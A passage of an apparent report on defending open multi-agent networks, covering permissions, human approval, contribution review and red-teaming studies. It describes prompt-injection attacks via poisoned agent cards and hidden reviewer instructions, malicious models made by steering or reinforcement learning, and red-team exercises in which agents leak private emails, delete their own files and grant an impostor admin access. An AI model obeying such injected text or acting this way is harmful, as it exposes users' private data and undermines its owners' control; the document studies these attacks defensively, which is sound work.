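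AGNTCY also proposes that a calling agent should declare in advance which operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing rights, since otherwise an attacker could declare whatever authority it wanted. The example network can already issue its own narrow tokens on its own site. The lack of a shared mechanism matters when its agents hand work to another organisation's agents.

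### Private data, outside text and a way out

An agent is especially dangerous when it can read private data, read text from outsiders and send information out. An outsider can then use that text to direct the agent to collect the private data and send it out. An operator can usually prevent this by removing any one of these three abilities.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* demonstrates the problem in a hotel-booking system built on A2A. The model behind the agent that assigned the work received the customer's booking, including payment details, and the agent cards of every possible helper. It also had a set of tools, one of which could send data to any web address. One card's description contained hostile instructions. The model sent the customer's details to an outside address and then assigned the booking as normal. Both actions used approved tools, so a list of permitted tools would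 not have stopped them.

Keysight sells security-testing products and gives no figure for how often the attack works, so the demonstration shows only that it is possible. But the weakness is in the system's design, so a better model would reduce the risk without removing it. The operator could tell the model that reads the cards only that somebody wants a hotel room, and have it pick a helper from a list. Ordinary software could then send the booking to the address the operator had approved for that helper. A malicious card might still lead the model to pick the wrong helper, so the list should contain only agents the operator would trust with a booking.

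An agent's means of sending information out can be hard to spot. The example network's summarising agent can't send email, but every participant reads its digest, so any private data it could see might end up there. An agent that answers questions about accounts seems to need all three abilities, because it reads a stranger's question, looks up private data and replies. The safe version can look up only the account of the person asking.

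Splitting the abilities among several agents works only if they don't pass free text to one another. If the agent that reads posts sends a written summary to an agent with private data, the summary can carry an injection. The agent that reads posts should instead send fixed fields, such as a post's number and a topic from a list.

### Human approval for what nobody can undo

In its 2025 text, OpenAI asks the model to take extra care with tool calls that may be impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Mowshowitz reports that in the new version, users can override the section on controlling side effects, which nobody could do before. That may change little in practice, but it is another reason to enforce approval outside the model.

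An operator can first make more actions reversible. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, a person no longer has to stop an agent's mistaken deletion in advance. The operator can then require approval only for actions that can't be reversed, such as releasing private data, paying money or publishing code that others will download immediately.

In AGNTCY's worked example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe. The agent passes the job to a specialist agent, which can read logs and monitoring data without asking for approval. When the specialist proposes restarting the payment service, the request goes back up to the engineer, who sees both the proposed action and the job it belongs to. The engineer's approval covers only that restart. Several steps would work with current software, including the checks on identity and on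 each tool call. AGNTCY still has to connect its approvals to A2A's request for authority and define the credential that follows.

The engineer's decision depends on what the approval screen shows. An A2A agent writes its own explanation of why it needs approval, and a hijacked agent could write a reassuring one. The screen should therefore take the action and its target from the request itself, and show the agent's explanation separately. If nobody answers in time, the software should refuse the request.

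Too many requests would also make the approval worthless. A moderator who has to approve 200 actions a day will probably stop reading them.

### What each participant may do

The example network could set its permissions as follows. An established account is one with a record of sound work.

| Action | New account | Established account | Operator's agent | Staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read posts, results and shared memory | Yes | Yes | Only what its task needs | Yes |
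| Post or submit a result | Yes, within a limit shared by all new accounts | Yes, within its own limit | Drafts only | Yes |
| Run code on the network's machines | In isolation, for minutes | In isolation, for hours | In isolation | In isolation |
| Review code | No | When chosen at random | Comments only | Yes |
| Change shared memory or the code library | Propose | Propose | Propose | Approve after tests |
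| Read private data | Its own | Its own | Only for the account it is serving | One case at a time, with a log |
| Send private data outside the site | Its own | Its own | Propose | Approve |
| Delete records permanently | No | No | No | With a colleague's agreement |

If the scoring program can fully test a result, software can approve it without staff review. Established accounts get higher limits and more computing time, but no permission that could do serious harm in a single use. Twenty good contributions are weak evidence that an account doesn't belong to a patient attacker, so they shouldn't be enough to gain access to anyone's private data.

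The operator's own agents have fewer permissions than their position might suggest, because they read strangers' posts all day and so are the most likely to encounter a prompt injection.

### Do tight permissions destroy the collaboration?

Collaboration depends on people building on one another's work in ways nobody planned, and an operator can't write a permission for a use it hasn't thought of. A participant who has to ask before every step may give up.

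Most useful contributors, though, seem to need only to read and propose. On EinsteinArena, KawaiiCorgi had to read another agent's failed arrangement and submit a better one, but never needed to edit the leaderboard. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project likewise only had to submit proofs. Both networks gave contributors broad read access, which lets strangers build on unfinished work. Both also had exact verifiers, so proposals could be judged quickly. Contributors would wait longer for a judgement on a network that deals mainly in opinions.

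The staff time required depends on how many contributions need more than this. Suppose 30 of the example network's 600 useful contributions a week require a special permission, and a staff member spends ten minutes considering each, for a total of five hours a week. Requiring the same approval for all 600 would take 100 hours, nearly all the working time of the operator's three staff.

Some work needs broader rights. An agent can't analyse confidential medical records from a public summary, and a long experiment may need tools that nobody listed at the start. The operator can give such a project its own workspace, with the data inside and no connection out, and let the agents work freely there. A person would then check only what leaves the workspace.

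The objection is strongest for maintainers, who decide what to accept. If only one person can approve changes, that person becomes a bottleneck and eventually tires. This happened to Lasse Collin at xz Utils, and the pressure to share the work helped Jia Tan gain control. Refusing to share write access can itself create a security risk. The example network could let several trusted participants approve routine changes, but require two people to publish a new version of any code that others install. At least one of the two should be someone the operator knows, because an attacker can easily supply a second account.

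## Review: spending limited attention on contributions

Participants who send irrelevant or careless contributions can use up a network's reviewing time without meaning any harm. If reviewers on the example network spend 15 minutes on each of the week's 1,000 contributions, they need 250 hours, about twice what the operator's three staff work in a week. Irrelevant and careless contributions take up 95 of those hours, while deliberately false contributions and attacks take up only five.

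Suppose a moderator first looks at every contribution for one minute and rejects anything obviously off topic or broken. This takes about 17 hours. If the moderator removes 300 of the 380 irrelevant or careless items, and wrongly removes 30 useful ones, reviewers have 670 left, which take another 167.5 hours. The total falls by about 66 hours, to 184. The network loses 5% of its useful work, but can recover some of it if senders can appeal.

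All 20 deliberately false or malicious contributions pass, because their senders made them look useful, and their share of the queue rises from 2% to 3%. The useful share also rises, from 60% to 85%, so reviewers may get used to approving contributions.

Three people still can't do 184 hours of work in a week. If the scoring program can settle 400 of the remaining 670 contributions, reviewers have 270 left and the total falls to about 84 hours. An operator without a verifier has to recruit reviewers from among its participants or accept fewer contributions.

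### What happened at curl

Open-source maintainers have faced this problem. A small team handles security reports for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for finding genuine flaws. Its lead developer, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, counted 32 reports so far that year. Two described genuine vulnerabilities and at least six were "AI slop", worthless text from a language model. He complained that a report took very little effort to submit and a lot to dismiss.

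According to the Linux news site LWN, Stenberg first tried to discourage the senders. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He also banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The project ended the bounty in January 2026.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that slop was no longer a problem in the reports that arrived from March onwards, although almost every report now involved AI. About 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, compared with 6% in his count from early 2025. Ending the payments probably removed the main reason to send junk, but its effect is hard to isolate because AI models improved over the same months and curl twice changed the site where it took reports.

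The better reports put more pressure on the team. Stenberg (2026) writes in *The pressure* that by late May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month, 18 arrived within 24 hours, about as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. A maintainer can often dismiss slop quickly, but when a detailed report describes a plausible flaw, they have to reproduce the problem, write a patch and explain it to the public. Helpful participants can therefore exhaust reviewers too, and a filter for bad contributions won't prevent that.

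curl responded by limiting what it promised to do. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support. Since 26 October, as Stenberg explains, it has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Only the more serious ones stay private on HackerOne, a platform for security reports. Anyone can now help to assess a minor flaw or check its fix. Attackers also get slightly longer to exploit it, which is why the project keeps serious flaws private. Over the last few years, the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of reports were below high severity.

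The new rule was in use in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. In September, an Anthropic researcher had used the company's scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time, a finding that a ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded.

### Limits on who may submit code

On GitHub, an outsider proposes a change by opening a pull request, which maintainers review and then merge or close. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* argues that AI has made pull requests much easier to create but no easier to review. It adds that most contributors are acting in good faith.

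GitHub has since given projects several ways to restrict submissions. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Extends Contribution Controls from PRs to Issues* (2026) lists the first ones. In February 2026, GitHub let projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who have the right to change the code. In June, it let projects cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open at once, and then let them restrict bug reports and other issues to collaborators. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced in August that an organisation can set the cap for all its projects together.

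A cap on pull requests makes contributors choose their best work before a reviewer sees any of it. In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, Nicholas Tindle of the AutoGPT project credits the cap with making his team "want to review pull requests again". GitHub picked the testimonials for its own announcement, so they are weak evidence of how well caps work in general.

Caps on pull requests per contributor may also do little to reduce slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop, from 1,074 contributors. The typical contributor had sent only one, so a cap of three would not have stopped them, though it would have done more to limit the contributor who sent 52.

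Raskin and colleagues also found that the problem had grown but was concentrated in a few projects. Maintainers marked 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025 as slop, and 342 of those opened in May 2026. The monthly number then stayed about the same until the study ended in July. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any marked pull requests, and two of those projects had 42% of the total. The true numbers are probably higher, because many maintainers may close slop without marking it. Even so, an operator should measure the slop in its own queue before copying rules from a project that gets much more of it.

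Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, took a different approach with a system called Vouch. People can't contribute until an existing contributor vouches for them, and contributors can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Each project sets its own standards for vouching and denouncing. According to a May 2026 copy of its contribution guide, Ghostty asks newcomers to describe, briefly and in their own words, the change they want to make. If a maintainer approves, the newcomer can submit code. Otherwise, software closes their pull requests.

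Vouching lets a project first judge a newcomer by a short description, which takes less time to read than finished code. It should work well against irrelevant participants and fairly well against careless ones, though a newcomer with a sensible plan can still write bad code. It does little against someone as patient as the attacker who put a backdoor in xz Utils. A network for agents would have to change the test, because the instruction to "write in your own voice" is meant to keep out machine-written text. It could instead ask for a small sample of work that a verifier can check.

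Other projects have gone further. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) and *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) collect examples, and *Contribution policy 2026* (2026) sets out the rules for Godot, a popular game engine. The table gives each project's latest recorded state.

| Project | Rule for outsiders | As of |
|---|---|---|
| curl | No payments, and minor flaws go to a public list | November 2026 |
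| Ghostty | A maintainer must first accept the issue that the code addresses, and AI-assisted work must meet further conditions | November 2026 |
| Ladybird | No pull requests from anyone but maintainers | November 2026 |
| tldraw and Flue | Reportedly close outside pull requests automatically and send proposals elsewhere | November 2026 |
| PocketBase | Only existing collaborators can open pull requests, as a temporary measure | September 2026 |
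| Kilo Code | No more than three open pull requests at a time, as a rule | September 2026 |
| Godot | Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission to propose a new feature | 2026 |

AI may not have been the only reason for Ladybird's rule. Godot calls review the largest bottleneck in its engine's development, and its rule has newcomers start with bug fixes and documentation, where mistakes are usually easier to spot.

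These restrictions most affect well-meaning newcomers, as GitHub acknowledges. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 294 projects, which estimated that maintainers merged an 18.18% smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests than they otherwise would have. Stricter maintainers or worse submissions could explain the difference.

Asking people to disclose AI use burdens newcomers less, but it relies on honesty, so it mostly identifies people who are willing to disclose. Within weeks of Ghostty's disclosure rule, about half of its pull requests included a disclosure, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Raskin and colleagues found disclosures in only 14% of the pull requests they studied. The projects had different rules, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent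 with what happened at curl.

Whether an AI wrote the code may also be the wrong question. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason for them to reject a pull request. The respondents wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fitted the project, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. An operator can require all of these without knowing who or what wrote the code.

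### An order of review

The example network can put the cheapest steps first, so that people see only what software can't settle.

| Step | What happens | Mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic screening | Software rejects work that is off topic, duplicated or incomplete | Irrelevant participants |
| Verifier | A program tests the work itself | Careless participants, and deceptive ones whose claims it can test |
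| Reviewer chosen at random | One reviewer judges what the verifier can't | Careless and deceptive participants |
| Second independent reviewer | Another reviewer judges high-stakes changes without seeing the first verdict | Malicious participants and their accomplices |
| Recorded reason | Reviewers write down what they checked and why they decided as they did | Careless participants who can improve, and dishonest reviewers |
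| Appeal | Somebody else reconsiders a rejection | Helpful participants whose work the network wrongly rejected |

Screening works better if the network asks senders for something that is easy to provide when their work is sound and hard to provide when it isn't. Stenberg asks for a reproducer, a script that the security team can run to see the flaw. A sender who has found a real flaw has usually written most of one already, and without it the team has to do that work. He also asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person, because somebody who can't explain the problem in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it. The example network could reject any code without a test and any claimed result without the data needed to repeat it.

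Recording reasons takes time, and most maintainers in the study by Raskin and colleagues gave none when they marked or closed a pull request. Standard labels make it quicker. The curl team puts a public label on each report to show whether they consider it a vulnerability and how severe it is, and will reassess if anyone makes a convincing argument. Without a reason, a sender whose script failed on empty files may send the same script again instead of fixing it.

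Recording the reason for a decision also makes appeals easier to answer. In February 2026, someone who had reported a bug to curl appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVEs (catalogue entries for publicly known vulnerabilities). curl had fixed the bug but refused to list it as a vulnerability, because an attack would have needed a series of very unlikely conditions. MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June. Each time, Stenberg sent much the same answer with a link to the original public discussion, so the maintainers never had to reconstruct their reasoning. The process took more than four months and ended on 24 June, when MITRE sided with curl.

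Appeals can become another way to exhaust reviewers. Suppose the screen rejects 330 contributions, 30 of them useful, and the senders of all 30 appeal, along with the senders of 75 others. At 15 minutes each, the 105 appeals take 26 hours and raise the total from 184 hours to 210, still less than the 250 needed to review everything. But agents can appeal automatically, and if they appealed all 330 rejections, the total would reach 267 hours, more than if there were no screen. The network should therefore allow only one appeal per contribution and require the appeal to address the recorded reason for rejection, for example with a corrected file or a test that now passes.

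### Letting models judge other models

An operator short of human reviewers could use language models to judge contributions. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, tested whether this keeps malicious models from spoiling a group's work. They started with five versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, each trained on different material. Then they added a sixth model that they had made malicious in one of four ways:

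- Prompting: they told the model to behave harmfully.
- Activation steering: while the model ran, they shifted its internal values towards a malicious personality.
- Fine-tuning: they trained the model on wrong, misleading or unsafe answers.
- Reinforcement learning: they trained the model with a reversed score, so that worse answers earned higher rewards.

They tried these models in eight methods of collaboration, two at each of four levels.

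| Level | Methods | How the models work together |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | LLM Router, Graph Router | A router picks a model to answer each question |
| Text | Text Debate, Text Feedback | Models read one another's answers or comments and revise their own |
| Word scores | Logit Average, Logit Contrastive | Software combines the models' scores for each possible next piece of text |
| Parameters | Greedy Soup, Dare Ties | Software merges the models into one |

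The researchers measured performance on ten datasets, two each for safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions. On average, adding a malicious model lowered scores by 7.12% in reasoning and 7.94% in safety.

The safety average combines two very different results. Scores fell by 22.05% on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, but rose by about 6% on SafetyBench, which uses multiple-choice questions. An operator who looked only at SafetyBench might have concluded that the malicious models were making the group safer.

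Routing was the most fragile level, because a router that picks the malicious model lets that model write the whole answer. With Graph Router, activation steering cut the share of correct answers on school maths problems from 73.8% to 26.0%. Logit Average showed no overall fall, since each model has only a small influence on each word. But methods like this need access to the models' internal scores or parameters, and often need the models to share a design. Strangers' agents in an open network are unlikely to meet either condition.

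Prompting a model to be harmful did much less damage than steering or training it to be. Prompted models lowered scores by 3.24% in routing and 3.65% in text methods, while models trained with reinforcement learning lowered them by 12.29% in routing. Tests that use only prompted attackers may therefore make a network look safer than it is. Damage also increased with the number of attackers, and CocoNot scores fell by 88.0% when the pool contained five malicious models.

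Yang and colleagues then tried to find and exclude the malicious models, testing two kinds of defence against the steering and reinforcement-learning attacks on five of the datasets. In the first, the models in the text methods voted on which of them looked suspicious. Routing had no vote, so the system sometimes used the router's second choice instead of its first. In the second, an outside judge scored each model's first answer and disabled the lowest scorers. They tried two judges, a general language model and a reward model, which is trained to rate answers.

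The researchers report that the defences restored 95.31% of the original performance on average, and that defences with an outside judge did 4.5% better than those without one. Averaging their published scores separately for each level gives a less clear result.

| Condition | Average score, routing | Average score, text methods |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious model | 55% | 48% |
| Malicious model, no defence | 41% | 46% |
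| Defence without a judge | 49% (second choice) | 52% (peer voting) |
| Language model as judge | 56% | 53% |
| Reward model as judge | 55% | 52% |

The judges' advantage comes almost entirely from routing, where no vote took place. When the models voted, they did about as well as the judges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an outside judge beats peer voting. However, only one of the six voters was malicious, and a vote is easier to corrupt in an open network, where one attacker can run many accounts.

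With a defence, the text methods scored higher than they had before any malicious model joined. Perhaps excluding the lowest scorers also removed some weak answers from honest models.

Recovery was worse on CocoNot, at about 89.2% on average and 75% in the worst case. These figures compare the defended score with the original one, so they understate how much damage remains. In the worst case, the score fell from 61.3% to 18.4% and recovered to 46.0%, which is 75% of the original score but restores only 64% of the points lost. In Text Feedback with the reinforcement-learning attacker, the CocoNot score was slightly lower with each of the three defences than with none.

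The models had only about seven billion parameters each and are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current agents. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attackers didn't try to adapt to the judges. If a judge scores only first answers, an attacker can give a good first answer and mislead the group later. An operator that uses model judges should have them score work throughout a task, and shouldn't expect a 95% recovery against attackers who try to hide.

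### When reviewers are part of the problem

Because the example network's reviewers are outside participants, an attacker may control some of their accounts. Suppose it controls a tenth of the accounts. If contributors could pick their reviewers, the attacker could approve all its own work. If one reviewer is chosen at random, the attacker has a 10% chance of controlling the decision, and with two it has about a 1% chance of controlling both.

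As with a verifier that samples at random, the attacker can raise these odds by resubmitting the same harmful change until the network assigns two of the attacker's own accounts to review it. The network should therefore send a resubmitted change back to its original reviewers.

Dishonest reviewers can also reject good work, perhaps to hold back a rival. If a high-stakes change needs two approvals, the attacker can block it by holding either seat, which happens 19% of the time. If a staff member settles split verdicts instead, the attacker again needs both seats to block a change. But it could still force a split on 18% of high-stakes changes, each taking up staff time. To detect this, staff can check the record for reviewers whose rejections they most often overturn. Hiding authors' names from reviewers would also make it harder for accomplices to recognise one another's work, although they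 could still arrange a signal in the text.

AI models used as reviewers add another weakness because they may read text that a person can't see. An author could hide an instruction to recommend acceptance in white text on a white page, or in a comment that the website doesn't display. Software can reduce the risk by giving the model only what a person would see. For submitted code, it can also run the model twice, with and without the author's comments and description. If the verdicts differ, a person should find out why.

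Some manipulation is visible, such as a confident claim that all tests passed. The model should get test results from the verifier, never from the author's description. A length limit would also help, since a long report gives an author more room to hide an instruction and takes a person longer to read. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives excessive length as one of the main complaints about AI-generated reports.

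A model reviewer can also fail without any manipulation. If it is built on the same model as the author, it may find the author's faulty reasoning convincing, as can happen among copies of one model in a quorum.

An honest mistake by an unaltered model is more likely to get past a language-model judge that shares the model's habits. *Among Us* is only weak evidence against this. Its judge worked well despite being the same base model from which the researchers had made the malicious ones, but they had altered the malicious models to give answers that the base model would not normally give.

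The 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl suggest that model reviewers are better suited to finding bugs than to judging their severity. curl's maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not even bugs and one as completely wrong. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases but had greatly overrated its importance. Part of the difference in ratings reflects curl's stricter standard, which the project had recently raised.

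*You can contribute if you* (2026), a framework for open-source policies, would let AI summarise or flag a contribution but leave the evaluation to the maintainer. The example network could follow this by letting model reviewers raise objections but not approve anything, since a wrong approval could put a backdoor in the code library, while a wrong objection wastes a few minutes. To limit the number of objections, the operator can require each one to come with a failing test.

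## Testing the defences with planted attackers

The example network's threat table records what its staff expect each defence to do. They can test these expectations by planting an attacker of their own, which security engineers call red-teaming. Someone acts as the participant described in one row of the table, and the staff measure what gets through, how long they take to notice, and how much useful work the defence prevents.

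### Designing a test

A test can follow six steps:

1. Choose a row, and write down what the planted attacker knows and may use.
2. Get the operator's written consent, and name someone who can stop the test.
3. Decide what will count as failure and what evidence will establish it.
4. Replace anything valuable within the attacker's reach with a decoy.
5. Run the attack, and record the harm and the time until somebody notices.
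6. Run the same defence on ordinary contributions, and count the useful ones it blocks or delays.

The third step is easy to do badly. *GreyZone* (2026), which examines automated red-teaming services, argues that evaluating one requires stating explicitly what counts as success and what evidence supports it. For an agent, the evidence should come from its actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can answer politely while leaking data through a tool, and such an agent would pass a test that looked only at its text.

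In the table's first row, for example, a post carries hidden instructions for the summarising agent. To test the defence, the engineer puts a made-up private record in the database and plants the post. The defence fails if the digest contains the record or repeats the instructions, or if anything in the database other than the digest changes. To protect participants, the site shows the post only to the staff and the summarising agent, and holds back any digest that contains planted text. The engineer doesn't tell the moderator or the research lead about the test, so they have to notice the attack in the ordinary way.

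For the sixth step, the operator can borrow what *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls "shadow mode", in which an agent works on real inputs while software blocks its effects. A new filter can run the same way, listing the contributions it would hold without actually holding them. If it lists 24 of the week's 600 useful contributions, the staff learn before any participant is affected that the filter would delay 4% of the useful work.

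Stopping a handful of planted attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. If a defence stops 20 out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a defence facing five real attacks a week would let through about 36 a year. Stopping 300 out of 300 lowers that upper limit to 1%.

Even then, the figure covers only attacks like the ones in the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team can find no risks in a system that has serious ones, and that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have and how many rounds they try. Testers should therefore be free to reword an attack after each failure. They should also use some retrained models, which did much more damage in *Among Us* than models only told to misbehave.

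### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents could post on a forum, send private messages, transfer money and trade. They had weeks of history with one another. The researchers found four kinds of attack that work only when agents interact.

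| Class | How it works in general | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | One message gets each agent to reveal data and pass the message on | All six agents in the test group did both |
| Amplification | An agent with a good reputation posts a false accusation, and others add to it | 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence |
| Trust capture | Accounts under one attacker's control vouch for one another | Many agents disclosed private information |
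| Invisibility | An innocent agent collects data on the attacker's behalf | Another agent gave it medical details about its principal |

In the propagation test, the attacker only sent one message. It circulated for over 12 minutes and triggered more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached a limit on how many actions they could take. The limit was ordinary software, and it worked even though every agent in the group had obeyed the message.

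The platform's reputation system gave less protection. During the amplification test, one agent called the discussion a witch hunt and received more downvotes than upvotes. Low scores restricted access to some tools, so a campaign like this could in principle take tools away from an innocent agent.

Trust capture worked on agents that were trying to be careful. They asked for confirmation, but the accounts that confirmed the request belonged to the attacker. One agent also added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions, where it would have remained even if the attacker's accounts had been closed.

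A few agents began to resist attacks without specific instructions. One regularly warned others about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its principal's data. Another wrote a post about privacy that became one of the most popular on the platform. Other agents later echoed the post's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

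This is encouraging but weak evidence. Microsoft Research doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded before and after the post, or whether the warier agents also refused more legitimate requests, as some did in the chemistry experiment by Peigné and colleagues. The privacy advice also spread much as the false accusation did, through a popular post that other agents repeated, so an operator can't count on helpful posts prevailing over harmful ones.

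The exercise also covers only selected cases on one company's platform, with models ranging from GPT-4o to versions of GPT-5, so it can't give failure rates for an open network today. But it gives the example network's staff four attacks to plant, all of which tests of a single agent would miss.

### Twenty researchers and six agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a second exercise, which focused on whom an agent obeys. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an isolated machine where it could run commands, and access to a shared chat server. Most also had email.

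The agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One researcher invented an urgent problem and persuaded an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, the agent sent it with the number still in it.

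A researcher tried to impersonate an agent's owner by copying the owner's display name, and the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

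In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added harmful instructions. The agent refused to follow them about half the time, but complied in every case once the researcher reworded them. It also shared the link with another agent without being prompted.

The agents held firm in several other tests:

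- One agent refused to broadcast a malicious message to other agents, even when the researcher encoded the message or hid it in an image.
- One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, however harmless the researcher made it sound.
- The agent that had disclosed the Social Security number refused to alter stored emails directly, because that would have bypassed the email system's normal controls.
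- Two agents rejected a message from someone who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.

The last success was less sound than it looked, because the agents checked the claim by asking the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the message described as stolen. They then reassured each other that they had been right.

The agents mostly refused requests that resembled well-known attacks and accepted ones that resembled office work. An operator should therefore plant many routine-looking requests, such as an appeal for help with a late report, as well as obvious prompt injections.

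Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and don't estimate how common they are. They ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and placed no restrictions on the agents' tools. A more careful owner would have prevented some of the damage. But an agent in an open network has to read what strangers write, so its owner can follow only part of that advice.

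Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so the agents might have passed a shorter test. One agent also posted about the experiment on Moltbook, and in a later test an agent sent a false accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list and beyond. The staff of the example network should therefore block outgoing messages from any agent they test.

### Changing the arrangement of agents

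Live exercises find failures but can't easily isolate their causes. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of organising agents while keeping the tasks and the model the same. In each, a user asked for something harmful, such as an abusive action on a website or malicious code. The table shows the shares of harmful tasks and of legitimate browser tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

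| Arrangement | Harmful browser tasks | Harmful coding tasks | Harmful desktop tasks | Legitimate browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 92.9% |
| A planner directing four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 97.6% |
| Four specialists working in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% | 95.2% |
| Four specialists who can all talk to one another | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% | 81.0% |

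The worst browser result, 38.0%, came from a planner with two specialists. A single agent sees the whole request and usually refuses it, but a planner may split it into innocent-looking clicks and form entries. Jones and colleagues similarly split the writing of vulnerable code between two models. In coding, agents handled design, code, review and testing in sequence, and the later agents may have mistaken a harmful request for an ordinary specification.

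Some of the gaps are only a few tasks wide. The desktop figures come from 44 tasks, so 4.5% is two tasks and 15.9% is seven. Of the 42 legitimate browser tasks, the single agent completed 39 and the planner's team completed 41. The difference on harmful browser tasks is much firmer, since the single agent completed 10 out of 100 and the planner with four specialists completed 31.

Giving agents more information about one another didn't reliably reduce harm. Hagag and colleagues tried two arrangements in three environments, and sharing the full history consistently helped in only one of the six combinations. The model also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, whereas Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists. The operator of an open network can pick a strong model only for its own agents.

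This study covers a malicious user giving orders to honest agents, but not hostile agents inside the group. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested those too. It has 300 attack tasks and 100 harmless ones for teams of four agents, in five fields including healthcare and finance. Three of its six types of attack corrupt members of the team. A Byzantine agent returns false or meaningless work, colluding agents conspire to carry out a harmful action, and contradicting agents with similar jobs give conflicting answers to derail the task.

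The next table averages their published results for ten models in three arrangements built with AutoGen, a toolkit for agent teams.

| Arrangement | Byzantine attack succeeds | Contradicting attack succeeds | Both colluding agents succeed | At least one colluding agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 44% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 47% | 23% | 13% | 34% |
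| Each agent picks the next one | 47% | 14% | 3% | 22% |

The last two columns show why an operator must define failure in advance. Collusion looks almost harmless if both agents have to carry out their part, but in a fifth to a third of cases at least one of them did. If that part was deleting a database, the owner would hardly care that the other agent failed. (For one model taking turns, Llama 3.1 8B, the two published figures contradict each other, so the averages in that row are approximate.)

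The agents almost never refused in these three attacks. They usually went along with the attack and then failed to complete it, so the low success rates don't show good judgement, and more capable agents might do more harm. The teams also did poorly on harmless tasks, using on average only 39% to 49% of the tools they needed, so some of the failures that the study attributes to a Byzantine agent might have happened without one. A language model decided which failures to attribute to the attacker, and it agreed less closely with human labels for Byzantine and contradicting agents than for the other attacks.

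Kavathekar and colleagues combine safety S and useful work U, each out of 100, into one score, 2SU/(S + U). A system that refuses everything has a U of zero and so scores zero, which makes the score a good guard against praising a defence that merely stops all work. A defence with 90 for safety and 40 for useful work scores about 55, while one with 70 for each scores 70. But the score weights both quantities equally, and the staff of a network that holds medical records would probably want to give safety more weight. The example network's staff should record the two numbers separately and apply their own estimates of how much harm each kind of error does.

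In both studies, the arrangement of the agents can change the outcome as much as the model does. In *TAMAS*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of direct prompt injections in one arrangement built with a second toolkit, CrewAI, and none in the three built with AutoGen. Useful performance was also a poor guide to safety in both studies. A fixed order of work did badly in both. In the other study, attacks on coding and desktop tasks succeeded most often under this arrangement, as did collusion and contradiction attacks in the AutoGen results of *TAMAS*. With CrewAI, however, collusion succeeded more often under a central manager than in a fixed sequence.

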